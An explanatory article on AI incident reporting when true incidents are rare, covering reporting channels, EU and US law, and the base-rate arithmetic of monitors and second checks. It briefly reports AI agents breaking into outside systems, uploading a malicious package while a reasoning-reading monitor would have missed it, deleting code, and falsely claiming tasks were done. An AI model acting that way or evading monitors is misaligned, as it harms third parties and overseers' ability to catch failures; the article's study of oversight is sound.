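# AI incident reporting when real failures are rare: keeping reports informative

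## How AI incidents are reported and how a reporting system is judged

AI incident reporting means collecting and checking accounts of incidents, which are events where an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or did something its operators had forbidden. An event that could have caused harm but did not is called a near miss. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had reporting systems. Those for AI are recent, and in late 2026 they consist of a few public databases, AI companies' monitoring of their own products, and a handful of new laws.

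Many kinds of AI harm are common. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes a blog post from one of the public databases that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". For harms like that, the difficulty is keeping up with the volume. Other events, such as a model escaping its developer's control and killing someone, are extremely rare or have never happened, as far as anyone knows. Between these extremes are failures that used to happen but are now scarce because of containment, meaning the controls that stop failures from happening or spreading. A reporting system for these scarce failures has a different difficulty, because most of the reports it receives are mistaken and a month without reports can mean either that nothing happened or that nobody saw it.

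### From event to record

Suppose a company's AI coding agent deletes a folder of customer files during a routine clean-up. This example is invented, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a real case in which an AI system deleted all of a company's code. Six things have to happen before the deletion appears in any incident count, and any of them can fail to happen.

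An incident can be reported only if someone notices it. If a nightly backup restores the folder before anyone opens it, the event is a near miss that no one sees. Harms spread thinly over many people are even harder to notice. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that the companies behind a system may be unable to detect these harms at all, so reporting depends on the people affected speaking up.

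Then someone has to attribute the loss to AI. The engineer who finds the files gone may blame a colleague or an old script. Finding the cause requires logs of what the agent did and whose permissions it used, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current AI agents may not support such tracing.

A report is any claim that an incident happened. It can come from a person or from an automated monitor, and a monitor's report is also called an alert. The engineer could write to the vendor, a manager or a journalist, or could choose not to report the incident. The evidence may also be split among several firms (the model's developer, the cloud host, the maker of the application), each with a piece that looks harmless alone.

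The next step is triage, or deciding which reports to check first, how thoroughly to check them, and which to set aside. Reviewers can overlook a true report at this stage because it resembles the forty mistaken ones before it.

A report starts as "suspected", and a reviewer then checks it. The reviewer confirms it if the evidence establishes an incident, discards it if the evidence rules one out, and marks it unresolved if the evidence does neither. A reviewer can discard a real incident by mistake, and an office that publishes only confirmed cases also leaves out the unresolved ones.

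The last step is counting, which is difficult because many reports can describe one event and one database entry can cover thousands. According to Abraham and colleagues, the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports in October 2025. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used the database to estimate how many conversations with US users included a chatbot encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it. For 2024, they found two fully matching entries, which represented two cases. For 2025, they found twelve, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The range was so high because a few entries rested on broad statements, including one by OpenAI about its users. Entries rose sixfold while estimated cases rose at least five-thousandfold, but neither increase measures the change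 in risk, which also depends on how many conversations US users had with chatbots.

The losses along this path compound. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people notice 80% of incidents, attribute half of those to AI and report half of what they attribute, and that triage and checking each let 90% of the true reports through. The record then holds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 16%, of the incidents that happened. Better reviewers could raise that to 20% at most, because the other 80% of incidents never reach a reviewer.

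### Where reports go in late 2026

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, distinguishes mandatory reporting, which regulations require; voluntary reporting, which an agency or profession invites; and citizen reporting by the public, journalists and watchdog groups. The public AI databases belong to the last kind. Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, and editors filter the submissions before publishing them. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software instead of submissions to find news stories about AI incidents on the web and classify them.

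AI incident databases rely heavily on news reports. Mengesha and colleagues judge that news-sourced databases capture only a fraction of AI harms and favour acute, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse ones. Reports also arrive late. Abraham and colleagues put the mean reporting delay at 170 days for 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles in the AI Incident Database.

Laboratories' own monitoring is faster and covers much more of what models do. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers: quick classifiers screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower and more expensive ones re-examine whatever was flagged, and other monitors periodically search the accumulated logs. People then have to check the alerts. It is hard to know from outside how much the automated monitors miss, but one study that Sidhu and colleagues cite found that people, not automated monitors, had reported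 38.3% of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services. Cloud service failures differ from harms to users, so the figure is at best a hint about how many harms go undetected. It does suggest that a laboratory relying on alerts alone would miss a good deal.

The table sets these channels beside the mandatory ones.

| Channel | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
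| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Its editors | No deadline | Yes |
| OECD monitor | No one; software collects news stories | OECD | Follows the news | Yes |
| AIAAIC repository | Anyone | Its editors | No deadline | Yes |
| Laboratory monitoring | Automated monitors, staff, users | The company's own reviewers | From immediate to periodic | Only if the company publishes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities; for some providers the EU's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | No duty to publish |
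| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models | Office of Emergency Services; another appropriate authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | No duty to publish |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of frontier models | New York State | 72 hours | No duty to publish |

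The New York deadline is the one the governor's office announced at the Act's signing in December 2025. New York has since adopted California's definition of a reportable incident. Mengesha and colleagues describe both states' laws as narrow because they bind only a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction outside the EU that required reports of AI incidents, though Wei and Heim also count a 2023 Chinese rule requiring companies to report illegal content to the government.

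The EU's AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing it that day, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). A few weeks earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. That delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, so it does not change the date for Article 73, the duty to report serious incidents, which is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists that duty as in force since 2 August.

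The reporting duty in Article 73 is in force, but it has little to apply to because the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk have been postponed. The Omnibus also changed Article 111(2). The Act now covers a high-risk system already on the market when those rules start only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company selling such a system in December 2026 can reasonably argue that it does not yet have to report incidents under Article 73. The guidance is not final either. The Commission published a draft with a reporting template in September 2025, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the Omnibus changes.

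The duty under Article 55 is firmer. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). But commentators are unsure how much the Act covers. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that the law required a report OpenAI submitted. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, concluded that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable but that future ones may not be. By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

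Legal reporting thresholds shape what an incident record can contain. The deleted folder of customer files would probably not be reported to any of the regulators in the table. It might be reported to the laboratory, and it would appear in a public database only if somebody made it public. Other industries handle this by collecting reports from many kinds of reporter. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation authorities hear of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most of those reports come through one central system, and at least ten others add to it.

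### Four measures

Engineers and epidemiologists judge a detection system by four numbers. Suppose a company examines 10,000 sessions with an AI agent, 100 of which contain a true incident, and a monitor flags some of the sessions.

| | True incident | Harmless event | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

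- **Prevalence** is the share of all cases examined that are true incidents: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of true incidents that the monitor catches: 90 of 100, or 90%. The same word applies to a human reviewer or to a whole reporting system, and the 16% worked out above was the sensitivity of a whole system.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless events that the monitor wrongly flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, here 99%.
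- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged cases that are true incidents: 90 of 189, or about 48%.

In practice, no one sees the whole table. Reviewers check only the sessions the monitor flagged, so they learn the top row and can calculate the positive predictive value from it. The 10 missed incidents remain unrecognised among the 9,811 sessions that no one opened. Sensitivity and prevalence both depend on the number of missed incidents, so an office cannot calculate either from its own files, however carefully it keeps them.

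If containment then succeeds, so that only one session in 10,000 contains a true incident, an equally good monitor still flags about 100 harmless sessions. Better containment does not remove look-alikes, the harmless events that are easily mistaken for incidents. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is now true. People who send reports learn that nothing comes of them, and people who check reports go months without seeing a real case and may no longer recognise one. If both groups give up, reports stop, just as they would if the hazard had disappeared.

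### Six phases of an AI harm

Abraham and colleagues borrow a scheme from public health to identify which stage of its life cycle a kind of AI harm has reached. Its rates are relative to exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could occur, such as miles driven or sessions run. "Endemic" means persistently present, as it does in medicine.

1. **No Evidenced Occurrence.** Nobody has observed an incident yet.
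2. **Rare Occurrence.** Incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate and without sustained growth.
3. **Rapid Expansion and Unmitigated.** Incidents grow faster than use of the systems does, and effective controls are missing.
4. **Endemic and Unmitigated.** The rate settles at a high level that controls have not meaningfully reduced.
5. **Endemic and Mitigated.** Incidents continue, but controls have visibly lowered their rate and severity.
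6. **Rare and Mitigated.** Incidents are infrequent and mild relative to exposure, and controls work, although the underlying risk remains.

Panels of experts decide which phase a harm is in by reviewing the data, because statistical models were found inadequate for this on their own. The sixth phase is proposed as a plausible long-term target for governance. A reporting system has the fewest incidents to collect in this phase, and a harm can leave it again when a control stops working.

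The sixth phase is hard to tell from the first two because all three leave few or no entries in the incident record. Abraham and colleagues warn that the first phase means "absence of evidence" and may reflect weak detection, and the same caution applies to the sixth. Placing a harm in the sixth phase requires knowing how much use the incident count covers and what share of real incidents the reporting system would have caught, neither of which the count itself provides.

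## Why the share of true reports falls as incidents become rare

Containment removes incidents but not events that merely look like them, so each report becomes less likely to be true, even if the people and software behind the reports work as well as before.

### One monitor, fewer and fewer incidents

Suppose a laboratory runs 10 million agent sessions a month and an automated monitor reads all of them. The monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

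In a month with 10,000 true incidents, the monitor flags 9,000 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 9,990,000 harmless sessions. Reviewers get 18,990 alerts, and 47% of them are true. The table shows what happens if containment cuts the number of incidents and nothing else changes.

| True incidents a month | True alerts | False alerts | All alerts | Share true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 18,990 | 47% |
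| 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 | 0.09% |

From the top row to the bottom row, incidents fall by 99.9% but alerts fall by less than half. As a result, the share of alerts that report a real incident drops from almost one in two to about one in 1,100.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Call the prevalence p, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f. Out of N sessions, p × N contain an incident, and the monitor flags s × p × N of those. The other (1 − p) × N are harmless, and the monitor flags f × (1 − p) × N of them. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels N and leaves:

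positive predictive value = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of an alert given an incident into the chance of an incident given an alert. It is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of true cases for each false one:

odds after an alert = odds before the alert × (s / f)

Statisticians call s / f the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.9 / 0.001, or 900. With ten incidents in 10 million sessions, the odds that a given session contains an incident are about 1 to a million. An alert raises them to 900 to a million, or roughly 1 to 1,100.

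Half of the alerts are true when the prevalence is about f / s, which for this monitor is one session in 900. Far below that point, a tenfold drop in prevalence cuts the share of true alerts roughly tenfold. Better sensitivity hardly helps. In the month with ten incidents, catching all of them would raise the share only from 0.09% to 0.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise it to 0.9%.

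### The same fall in measles reports

Measles surveillance shows this effect. Doctors in many countries suspect measles when a patient has a rash and fever along with a cough, runny nose or red eyes, but several other infections cause the same symptoms. In four US studies conducted between 1981 and 1994, the share of patients meeting criteria like these who had measles fell from 74% to 1% as incidence fell from 171 to 1.3 cases per 100,000 people.

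Bayes' rule roughly predicts that fall. Incidence dropped by a factor of about 130, which would lower the predictive value from 74% to about 2% if the definition's sensitivity and the frequency of look-alike illnesses stayed the same. An exact match would have been surprising because the studies covered different periods and populations.

*Assessment of the performance of a definition of a suspected measles case* (Oliveira, Camacho and colleagues, 2006) reports blood tests from 1,221 patients who came to three clinics in Niterói, Brazil, with a rash between 1994 and 2003. The tests confirmed measles in 31 patients, all during an epidemic from August 1997 to February 1998. All 31 met the definition of a suspected case. The definition's specificity was about 59% both during the epidemic and over the whole decade, so it was no worse at excluding other illnesses in quiet years. Yet 60% of the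 patients who met it during the epidemic had measles, compared with 6% over the whole period.

An office that sees the share of true reports fall should therefore first check whether incidents have become rarer. The fall alone does not show that reporters have become careless or that a monitor has broken.

### From intrusion detection to AI monitors

Computer security researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied Bayes' rule to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the quality of the detector while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson's hypothetical example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Every ten records make up one event, so there are 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

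Suppose the detector catches both intrusions and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000. It then produces two true alarms and one false alarm a day, so about 66% of alarms are true. If it catches a more realistic 70% of intrusions, 58% of alarms are true. If it catches both intrusions but flags one harmless event in 1,000, a rate that sounds excellent, it produces 100 false alarms a day. Only about 2% of alarms are then true, and people will stop paying attention to them.

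Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits what such a detector can do, and that engineers should compare that rate with the number of intrusions they expect. Axelsson compared published test results with the target of one false alarm per 100,000 events and found that several detectors exceeded it by a factor of ten to a thousand. A few that searched for known attack patterns came close to the target, but it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the tests.

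Developers of AI monitors now often report predictive value, but usually for failures that are fairly common. *StepShield* (2026) tested ways of detecting AI agents that go rogue. The best method, a language model that judged the agent's behaviour, had a sensitivity of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. The paper calculates that 60% of its alerts would be true "even at realistic base rates", meaning the 8.1% of rogue cases in its own test set. In the imaginary laboratory's month with ten incidents, the same judge would flag about 560,000 harmless sessions, and one alert in 59,000 would be true. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can flag unethical actions before an agent carries them out, assumes a prevalence of 8%. It calls a monitor informative if at least 70% of its flags are true and it misses no more than 25% of the bad cases. None of the models it tested met that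 standard, even at that prevalence.

Some AI failures have a prevalence of several percent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that wrongly claim to have completed a task. When its detector flagged 10% of the test sessions, half of the flags were true, and those true flags covered 72% of the false claims. This implies that about 7% of the sessions contained a false claim. Reviewers of a failure this common see plenty of real cases. The difficulties in this section apply to rare failures, whether containment made them rare or they always were.

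The monitor with the highest predictive value, meaning the largest share of flags that are true, is the same whether incidents are common or rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared tools that check manuscripts for references invented by AI. If 2% of references are invented, about 16% of the flags from the best independent tool are true. The tools that flag most readily catch at least 87% of the invented references, but under 3% of their flags are true. The ranking by predictive value stayed almost the same as prevalence varied from 1% to 5%, because it depends on the likelihood ratio. A laboratory can therefore compare monitors on a test set full of incidents, as long as the error rates carry over to real use. The predictive value itself will be lower in real use, where incidents are rarer.

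Real monitors can have much lower false-positive rates than the monitors in the published tests. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. Even if all 1,000 alerts had been false, the false-positive rate at the moderate level would have been at most about 0.01%, a tenth of the imaginary monitor's rate. At that rate, with a sensitivity of 90% and one incident per million sessions, about 1% of alerts would be true. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged everything that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the monitor's sensitivity to incidents that no employee noticed.

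### Adding a second check

The usual remedy is to recheck the alerts with a slower, more careful method. Suppose the laboratory runs a second check, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, on all 10,009 alerts from the month with ten incidents. On average, it passes 8.55 of the nine true alerts and 100 of the 10,000 false ones. About 109 alerts remain, and 8% of them are true. The likelihood ratios of the two checks multiply to 900 × 95 = 85,500, which raises the odds from 1:1,000,000 to about 1:12.

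An 8% chance that an alert is real is far better than 0.09%, and a few people can handle 109 alerts a month. But the second check lowers sensitivity. It can't recover the incident that the monitor missed, and it wrongly rejects another 0.45 incidents on average, so the combined sensitivity is 85.5%.

Laboratories already screen in two stages. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document, a second stage filters out false positives and leaves about 50 sessions a week for researchers to read. Anthropic used two stages on a larger scale after Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An initial scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that the company already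 knew about and no others as severe. Fewer than one in a million of the initial flags led to an incident of that kind, so the review was practical only because software did it.

The calculation for the imaginary laboratory assumes that the second check wrongly passes 1% of the harmless sessions that the monitor has flagged. But these are the harmless sessions that look most like incidents. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 false alerts come from staff running authorised security tests, and that the second check wrongly passes all of these as attacks. It also passes 1% of the other 8,000 false alerts and the 8.55 true ones. About 2,089 alerts remain, which is a fifth of the original number rather than the hundredth the laboratory expected, and 0.4% of them are true.

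Testing the second check on a random sample of harmless sessions would hardly reveal this. The 2,000 security tests are only 0.02% of all sessions, so the measured false-positive rate would be about 1.02%. The laboratory has to measure the second check's false-positive rate on false alerts from the monitor instead.

Checks can also miss the same incidents. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the company's incidents. They would have missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A second monitor might add little if it read the same reasoning. Anthropic's live blocking monitors, by contrast, reliably caught the behaviour.

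A second check therefore helps most when it uses different evidence. A reviewer who phones the team that ran the session can quickly learn that the attack was an authorised test, which rereading the transcript might not reveal. Measles programmes follow up a doctor's suspicion with a blood test for the same reason, though blood tests also produce false positives. *The utility of measles and rubella IgM serology in an elimination setting* found that only 17.4% of positive antibody tests in Ontario, where measles no longer circulates, were true cases.

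### Losses that do not follow from Bayes' rule

When incidents become rare, three separate things can get worse: the share of reports that are true, knowledge of how often incidents happen, and people's attention. People often describe these as a single decline in which the reports become "noise", but only the fall in the share of true reports follows from the arithmetic.

Reviewers can still estimate the incident rate when the predictive value is very low. If they check all 10,009 alerts properly, they find the nine true ones, and dividing nine by the 90% sensitivity gives an estimate of ten incidents. This estimate is rough because, given chance variation, a count of nine is compatible with about 5 to 19 incidents a month. It is much less precise, in relative terms, than an estimate based on 9,000 cases, but it is enough to show that incidents are very rare, provided the sensitivity really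 is 90%.

Alerts show roughly how many incidents occurred only if someone checks them and the monitor's sensitivity is known. The number of false alerts varies by about 100 from month to month through chance alone, so if incidents doubled from 10 to 20, the nine extra alerts would not be noticeable in the total. Nine cases are also too few to show a gradual decline in sensitivity. Being right about nearly all the sessions it leaves unflagged doesn't show that the monitor detects incidents, because with ten incidents in 10 million sessions, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9999% of them.

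Managers can influence how much attention reviewers pay to reports. Axelsson believed that a low share of true alarms would teach a security officer to ignore all alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate. No one had tested this on intrusion detection at the time, so Axelsson relied on studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. Reviewers may also lose the skill to recognise a real case.

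The records from Niterói hint at the same thing. Over the decade, 522 patients met the definition of suspected measles, but doctors reported only 49 of them to the authorities. Based on the published rates, about 52 of the 522 came during the epidemic, and doctors reported 38 of those. Outside the epidemic, they reported 11 of about 470. None of the 470 had measles, so the doctors missed no cases, and it was reasonable to suspect measles less when none was circulating. But doctors who report one qualifying patient in 43 might easily fail to report the first case of the next epidemic.

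If tired reviewers paid less attention and recognised only half of the true alerts they read, the laboratory would find four or five of its ten incidents instead of nine. It could then wrongly conclude that containment had improved again.

### When a report is worth checking

Alerts with a 0.09% chance of being true are still useful to a laboratory that has no better ones, because its alternative is to read sessions at random. Reading the 10,009 alerts turns up nine incidents every month, while reading the same number of random sessions each month would turn up about one incident every eight years.

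The opposite mistake is to treat every alarm as real. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal wastes resources because most are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless. It recommends setting a policy for responding to signals. Checking a report usually takes far fewer resources than acting on it, so a policy can call for checking many reports even if few lead to a shutdown.

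A report merits checking when

probability that it is true × loss averted if it is true > cost of the check

Suppose each check costs $20 in reviewer time. If an alert has a 0.09% chance of being a real incident, checking it is worthwhile if catching an incident averts a loss of more than about $22,000. The laboratory would spend about $200,000 a month checking all its alerts and find nine incidents.

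Once the laboratory has the second check, it can apply the rule separately to each group of sessions. The figures below are for the month with ten incidents, and they assume that the monitor and the second check do not share mistakes.

| Sessions | Number | True incidents, on average | A $20 check is worthwhile if it averts more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by the monitor and passed by the second check | 109 | 8.55 | $250 |
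| Flagged by the monitor but cleared by the second check | 9,900 | 0.45 | $440,000 |
| Never flagged | 9.99 million | 1 | $200 million |

How much people should read therefore depends on the kind of harm. If the monitor looks for agents that delete customers' files, and catching one early saves $5,000, people should read only the 109 alerts. If it looks for agents that break into other companies' systems, and catching one early saves $5 million, people should also read the 9,900 alerts that the second check cleared. Almost no harm justifies having people read every unflagged session, though a cheaper automated search or a small sample may be worthwhile.

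The same rule applies to how suspicious a monitor should be. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models that audit the work of other AI systems, on a set of items of which half were flawed. When the auditors also saw a detailed record of the steps behind each item, their miss rate fell from 1.4% to zero, but the share of correct items they wrongly flagged rose from 39% to 60%. Per 1,000 items, that is seven fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only one item in 1,000 were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 15,000 times as harmful.

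Measles programmes accept many false alarms for this reason. Oliveira and colleagues argue that when measles is close to elimination, missing a case is much worse than wrongly suspecting one. They reason that a missed case can start an outbreak, while laboratory tests and follow-up will probably correct a wrong suspicion. They also warn that a high false-positive rate can misdirect control measures and raise their cost.

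The loss averted is the hardest number to estimate. It is smaller than the total harm of an incident, because a check cannot undo damage that has already happened and can only stop it from spreading or prevent a repeat. It also depends on how well reviewers recognise true incidents. If a reviewer recognises only half of them, each check averts half as much loss on average, and the $22,000 threshold becomes $44,000. If a laboratory's reviewers become less attentive, the checks can therefore stop being worth their cost, even if the monitor is as good as before.

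## Finding out whether incidents are rare or merely unreported

A laboratory that confirms half as many incidents as last year does not yet know whether its AI agents have become safer, because the number of incidents that reach its records depends on three things:

reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents reported

### How reports can halve

Suppose customers run 10 million agent sessions a month, 20 incidents happen per million sessions, and people report half of the incidents. If reviewers make no mistakes, they confirm 100 incidents a month. The table shows three ways for that number to fall to 50.

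| What changes | Sessions | Incidents per million sessions | Share reported | Incidents | Reported incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 million | 20 | 50% | 200 | 100 |
| Customers use agents half as much | 5 million | 20 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Agents become twice as safe | 10 million | 10 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| People report half as often | 10 million | 20 | 25% | 200 | 50 |

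The laboratory can tell from its session count whether use has fallen. To tell safer agents from weaker reporting, it needs a second source of incidents that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report. Suppose customers can claim refunds for lost files, and 40 of the 200 monthly incidents lead to a claim. At first, 20 of those 40 claims, or 50%, match a report. If agents become twice as safe, claims fall to 20 and 10 of them match a report, which is still 50%. If people instead report half as many of their incidents, claims stay at 40 and 10 match, which is 25%. This percentage estimates the share of all incidents that people report, provided that customers who claim refunds are no more likely than others to report.

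The three factors can also offset each other. If use doubles while people report half as often, the laboratory still confirms 100 incidents a month, even though the actual number has risen from 200 to 400.

### Choosing what to divide by

Exposure is often the hardest factor to measure. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that regulators can divide self-driving car crashes by miles driven but have no comparable figure for most other AI harms. Nobody records how many deepfakes people make or see. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but that figure doesn't show how many hiring decisions AI influences.

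In healthcare, Santoro describes three possible units for calculating incident rates: every output of an AI system, every clinical decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose a hospital records ten harms in a month with 5,000 such encounters, 20,000 such decisions and a million outputs. The rate is one harm per 500 encounters, per 2,000 decisions or per 100,000 outputs. If the software then starts to produce twice as many background risk scores for each patient, the rate per output halves even though patients are no safer. A laboratory that counts agent actions instead of sessions can mislead itself in the same way when its agents start to take more steps per task.

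### A test on self-driving cars

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and the miles they drive every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these official records with the news-based AI Incident Database by applying their six-phase scheme to both.

The database held 75 self-driving incidents over 128 months, and 57% of those months had none. In the 85 months that the database and California's reports both covered, the phases inferred from the two sources matched 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

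Much of the disagreement comes from the 46 of 85 months in which the database had no incidents. The rules classified these months as "No Evidenced Occurrence", but companies reported at least one collision to California in each. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. The mean reporting delay of 170 days doesn't explain the mismatch, because shifting the two series against each other by up to six months never produced a statistically significant correlation.

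Some mismatch was inevitable, because companies must tell California about even scraped bumpers, which rarely make the news, and the database includes some incidents from outside the state. The test shows that the database is a poor guide to how often self-driving cars collide. It might be a better guide to deaths, which reporters rarely ignore.

Abraham and colleagues read the database entries themselves to show that experts can do better than the statistics. They set aside Tesla's cars, which human drivers supervise, and assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that the number of incidents follows miles driven. They identified three turning points in California: the first incident involving Waymo, in February 2016; the arrival of its competitor Cruise, seen in an incident in June 2022; and Cruise's withdrawal after a collision in October 2023. They write in the conference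 abstract that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

The evidence for that is thin. The two Cruise dates come six months and two months after the nearest shifts that software found in California's collision counts, and the same software missed both shifts when it analysed the database. But the readers had written the paper and had also analysed California's data, so they weren't blind to it. The turning points are also changes in how many cars were on the road. The reading assumed that risk per mile was fairly steady, so it could not show that experts can detect a change in risk or in the share of incidents reported. A better test would ask experts who haven't seen California's figures to say when the risk per mile changed.

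Their second case, deepfakes, has no official record to check against. They analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, adjusted for media attention, and estimated exposure from the popularity of eight software tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. The adjusted risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the number of incidents surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Under the six-phase rules, this period was "Endemic and Mitigated". They changed the label to "Endemic and Unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced the risk at a structural level. This was reasonable, but it came from their knowledge of deepfakes, not from the incident data.

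### Comparing trends instead of counts

Mengesha and colleagues ask the easier question of whether harm is growing faster or slower than exposure. An analyst first writes a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which events to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using an authoritative source if one exists, a combination of partial sources if not, and expert judgement as a last resort. If the experts can't agree, or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. Otherwise, the analyst uses the two trends to assign one of four trajectories.

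| | Harm per unit of exposure falls | Harm per unit of exposure rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

Their main example is chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it. No source gives a count of such conversations, so they combined several sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to the estimated number of US users of all chatbots, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's test results, they estimated that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. That makes about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million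 in 2025.

Harm therefore grew by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so the share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. The trajectory is "Mitigating", even though harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million from the year before. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, and gave "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%.

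The calculation estimates harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses, so the number of conversations largely cancels out when harm is divided by exposure. The result therefore depends mainly on the bad-response rate in one company's tests of its own models, which the calculation applies to every other chatbot. The result is still more informative than the incident databases, which captured a tiny fraction of these conversations.

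Mengesha and colleagues declined to make a judgement about AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial organisations. In data collected by Verizon, a telecommunications company, breaches at such organisations fell from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall to noise and to changes in which organisations contribute data. An analyst who looked only at the figures for large organisations might have concluded that attacks on them had more than halved.

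A database that captures 5% of incidents every year still shows the right trend, because a constant bias cancels out when comparing one year with another. But as incidents become rare, people who see mostly mistaken reports may stop reporting, which would lower that share. The trend would then exaggerate the improvement, and the analyst would again need a second source.

### Estimating what two sources both missed

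Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many cases are missing from every list. Suppose source A records 60 incidents and source B records 40, with 24 in both. Source A caught 24 of B's 40 incidents, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all incidents, its 60 entries imply a total of 100. In general:

estimated total = (number in A × number in B) / number in both

The two lists together hold 76 different incidents, so about 24 escaped both.

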